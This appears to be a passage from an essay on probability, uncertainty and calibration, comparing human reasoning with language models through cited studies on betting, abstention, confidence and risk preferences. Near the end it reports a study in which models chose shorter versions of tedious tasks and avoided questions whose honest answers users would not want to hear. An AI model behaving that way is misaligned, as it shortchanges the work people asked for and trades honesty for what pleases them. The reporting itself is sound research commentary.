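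If Knight and Keynes were right, a machine that gives a 30 per cent chance of war in twenty years has no basis for that number. Frank Ramsey had already replied to this view in a 1926 essay that criticised Keynes's earlier work on probability. He argued that degrees of belief show in what people are willing to do. Someone who will pay up to £30 for a ticket worth £100 if war breaks out is acting as though the probability of war were 0.3. People make such bets all the time, since anyone who walks to the station is in effect betting that the train will run.

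Ramsey's reply shows how to find a person's probability for an event, but not that the evidence supports that number. The method may also give only a range. If a woman won't pay more than £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, and won't sell it for less than £60, her choices fit any probability from 0.2 to 0.6. Many people's bets on Ellsberg's urns raise the same difficulty, because no single set of probabilities fits them.

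In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested the whole set of axioms behind expected utility theory and found that people's choices were as consistent with the theory when the odds were unknown as when they were known. This favours Ramsey, though other theories had more room to explain choices under unknown odds, and people differed considerably. A laboratory bet also involves a much simpler unknown than a war twenty years away.

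Ramsey's method can be applied to machines too. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) questioned nine language models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out. For each case they requested 16 responses, including probabilities, practical decisions and bets. They then checked whether a single number per case, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back.

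In one kind of bet, the model would gain 2 points if the event happened and lose 1 if it didn't. An agent that assigns the event probability p should accept when 2p − (1 − p) is above zero, which means p is above one third. In other versions, Smolin and Wilder stated that threshold directly or described penalties for errors that implied the same threshold. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept when the choice was framed as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested for this, responded to the three versions in mostly the same way. One number per case predicted the responses of capable models well.

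Capable models can therefore pass a version of Ramsey's test, at least in one-off decisions. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this amounts to having beliefs in the human sense. As Keynes worried, an agent can also be perfectly consistent in its bets on the price of copper without having good grounds for any of them.

### Suspecting that something is missing

An artificial system can assign probability only to possibilities it can represent, while a person can suspect that she has left something out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why the system's limit is hard to overcome by comparing two agents. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold in mind every game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Because she is smaller than that world, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it.

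This undermines the usual guarantees of Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent starts with a collection of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that fit its observations. If the truth isn't in the collection, the agent can become certain of something false. Suppose an agent thinks a coin must land heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time and gives the two equal probability, but the coin is really fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70 per cent by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 1,000 tosses with 513 heads and 487 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are

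(7/3)^(513 − 487) = (7/3)^26

or more than 3 billion to one. The agent is almost certain that the coin is heavily biased, because it has compared the two hypotheses only with each other.

A simple check would expose the mistake. If the coin landed heads 70 per cent of the time, the agent should have seen about 700 heads, with a standard deviation of about 14. The actual count is nearly 13 standard deviations too low. A programmer can include such a check, so a machine can detect that its hypotheses are inadequate without knowing what is missing. The programmer can also reserve some probability for "none of these". But that hypothesis makes no specific predictions, so it doesn't help the agent choose unless the agent has another rule, such as Cohen and Hutter's pessimism.

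People face the same difficulty. They too are smaller than their world, and a vague suspicion that they have overlooked something doesn't show which act is better, as the argument from unawareness showed. People also don't always have this suspicion when they need it, as van Dantzig's apparent omission of warming caused by emissions suggests.

Language models can sometimes detect that a question is missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that had no definite answer or left out something essential. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Some models did almost perfectly on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but on a set of medical questions, some hardly ever abstained when they should have. Larger models did little better than smaller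 ones. The models included GPT-4o and o1, which newer systems have since overtaken.

Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined to answer 24 per cent less often, on average, than the versions without it. Their reasoning sometimes included doubt, but they then invented the missing details and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often don't use it when responding.

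### From doubt to action

Doubt can make a person stop and look again without their deciding that it should. In an artificial system, the designer decides what uncertainty does, because a computed variance has no effect unless some rule uses it. An optimistic or pessimistic agent's rule uses the variance, but a risk-neutral reward maximiser's rule does not.

Language models are harder to classify, because training shapes their behaviour without anyone writing down a decision rule. Kumaran and colleagues investigated whether a model's confidence affects what it does. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and it got 63.7 per cent right. They then repeated the questions with the option of not answering and advised the model to be careful. It declined 56.6 per cent of them and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor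 of which questions it would decline than their difficulty was. It was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between its activity on questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. The model declined 66.5 per cent of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent under the strongest push towards high confidence. The intervention worked mostly by changing the model's confidence in its answers, and less by changing how much confidence it needed before answering.

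Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a much weaker link when they changed the stakes. A right answer scored 1, declining scored 0, and a wrong answer lost a penalty of λ. A model with confidence p should answer only if p − (1 − p)λ is above zero, which means that

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 91 per cent confidence for a penalty of 10 and 99 per cent for a penalty of 100. But the models kept answering almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence there was 67 per cent. With a penalty of 10, answering at that confidence has an expected score of about −2.6 (0.67 − 3.3).

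The researchers also calculated how the models would have scored if a separate program had applied the formula to their stated confidence. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, adjusted for the size of the penalty.

| Model | Score from its own choices | Score with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
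| GPT-5 nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The formula helped every model, so their stated doubts contained useful information that their choices didn't reflect. But the models were still too confident, since refusing every question would have scored 0, which is higher than any of them scored.

These results may differ because the tasks left different amounts for the model to work out. In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and the models largely adjusted. In the penalty experiment, the models had to work out the threshold from the stakes. GPT-5.6 Terra did this fairly well in Smolin and Wilder's bets, so the weakness may be fading in newer models. The link between confidence and action can still be fragile. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original wording of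 the instruction to decline, and responded reliably only after the researchers tried 20 paraphrases.

Human doubt leads more readily to hesitation, but hesitating doesn't always help. In a study by Tversky and Shafir, students were willing to pay to postpone a decision about a holiday until they knew their exam result, even though the result probably wouldn't have changed their decision.

### Knowing one's own reliability

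A forecaster is well calibrated if things she considers 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. Like machines, people are poorly calibrated. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average the models were 88 per cent confident and 79 per cent correct. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34 per cent, but the true chance was under 10 per cent.

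A forecaster whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty can be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, without any general tendency towards overconfidence. Suppose their accuracy falls from 90 per cent on easy questions to 50 per cent on hard ones, while their confidence falls only from 80 to 65 per cent. They are then underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones.

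ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared 15 models directly with a person. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four answers and honestly reports 25 per cent confidence expects

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

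The two best models scored 0.103 and the person scored 0.105, but five models did worse than the honest guesser. The person was one volunteer who had one minute per question, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

Calibration on questions with known answers may not carry over to harder ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 unsuitable ones. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7 per cent, and it settled 9, or 10.3 per cent.

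| Stated chance of success | Number of conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model's probabilities were far too high, but their ranking was informative. Part of the overconfidence probably comes from the optimizer's curse, because the model chose the conjectures itself. Mathematicians who choose their own problems risk the same mistake. Khaitan and colleagues note that some mathematicians spend years on problems they never solve.

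Even within one line of models, calibration depends on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while some models from a month earlier were overconfident by more than 25 points. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that when six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, the stated confidence of five gave no useful indication of whether they were right.

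Training is one possible cause of poor calibration. That paper cites work by Xie and colleagues suggesting that models trained to imitate examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while training with rewards encourages overconfidence. If so, poor calibration comes from how developers train particular models, not from representing doubt as a number.

### Theories and past data

*Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) argues that people foresee the future by reasoning from causal theories, while AI predicts it from past data. People can hold a belief that the available data don't support, which Felin and Holweg call a data–belief asymmetry, and then run experiments to produce new data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight.

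A forecaster in 1900 who knew only of 50 failed attempts at powered flight would give the next attempt a 1 in 52 chance of success, by the same reasoning as in the earlier example of the button that didn't work. The Wright brothers had a theory of what a flying machine needed, which they used to decide what to test. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel to measure how different wings performed. *Theory-Based Decisions* makes a related point, that differences in belief give people new options to choose from.

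The argument fits a program that learns from fixed records, such as the one trained on old patient data, because such a program can't run experiments. It doesn't fit every artificial system. The agent that tried one of two unmarked taps generated new data to learn what its actions did. Engineers can also build theories into machines. For example, projections of sea level in 2100 come largely from computer models of the physics of oceans and ice, not just from past tides.

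*A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holwig*, an online critique, rejects the claim that AI systems cannot form causal theories of their own. The solutions to the nine conjectures are some evidence that a system trained on past data can produce new knowledge, since they were not in the literature. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the solutions, although a few rest on geometric facts that the researchers had to supply as assumptions. But a mathematician, unlike the Wright brothers, can test an idea by reasoning alone, so the result is weaker evidence about foresight in business or politics.

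Flight is also an example chosen in hindsight. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines had theories that contradicted the data too, and their machines never worked. A theory can justify doubting a forecast based on past cases, but only if there is some reason to trust the theory.

### Choices about unknown odds and delays

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave several small language models a choice that psychologists also give people, between a gamble with even odds and a draw from an urn with unknown odds. Most of the models almost always chose the known odds, a much stronger preference than people typically show. When the researchers steered the models towards sadness, two became less averse to the unknown odds, which resembles an effect psychologists have found in people.

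Results on known risks vary more, and neither boldness nor caution seems typical of language models as a group. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), every model tested was risk-averse when choosing investments, though the degree differed between developers. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that in a gambling task, GPT and Gemini models were more risk-averse than people, but the other models were more risk-seeking.

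In experiments on delay, a model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that the discount curves used for people may not best describe AI systems. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but preferred the 20 cents when the earlier payment was 16 cents. The model's explanation was that this reflected a common human pattern, often involving hyperbolic discounting.

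The choices don't support that explanation, because an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.94 per week would switch at the same point. It would value the 20 cents, which would arrive three weeks later, at 20 × 0.94³, or about 16.6 cents. Detecting hyperbolic discounting requires at least two different delays, as in Ainslie's example. The model may have been repeating what people say about such choices. It also had nothing to gain from the money and no need to fear that someone would break the promise.

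A model's stated preferences may not match its behavior. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles that models endorsed with their choices in detailed scenarios, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the size of any mismatch depends on how researchers ask. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that choices in imaginary scenarios are still only statements. They had each of 20 models start work on whichever task it chose.

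Models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative and of similar length. The difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't want to hear. These experiments didn't include unknown odds or delayed rewards, so they don't show whether a model that prefers known odds in a questionnaire would also avoid unfamiliar methods in a long task. The penalty experiment comes closer to testing this, and in it the models' stated doubts had little effect on what they did.

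### What belongs to every artificial system

Any artificial system that people could build is smaller than the world it acts in, so it may be unable to represent some possibilities. Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every world a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself. In any artificial system that people could build, a stored probability also has no effect until some process uses it. Both limits apply to people too, if beliefs depend on signals in a brain.

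Most of the other differences depend on the system's design. A system may or may not check whether its hypotheses fit the data, run experiments, or decline questions when appropriate. Designers can also adjust its attitude to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes retraining an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, after which its choices closely matched the targets. Two copies of one model, retrained to different levels, could therefore give an investment the same chance of success but differ on whether to buy it.
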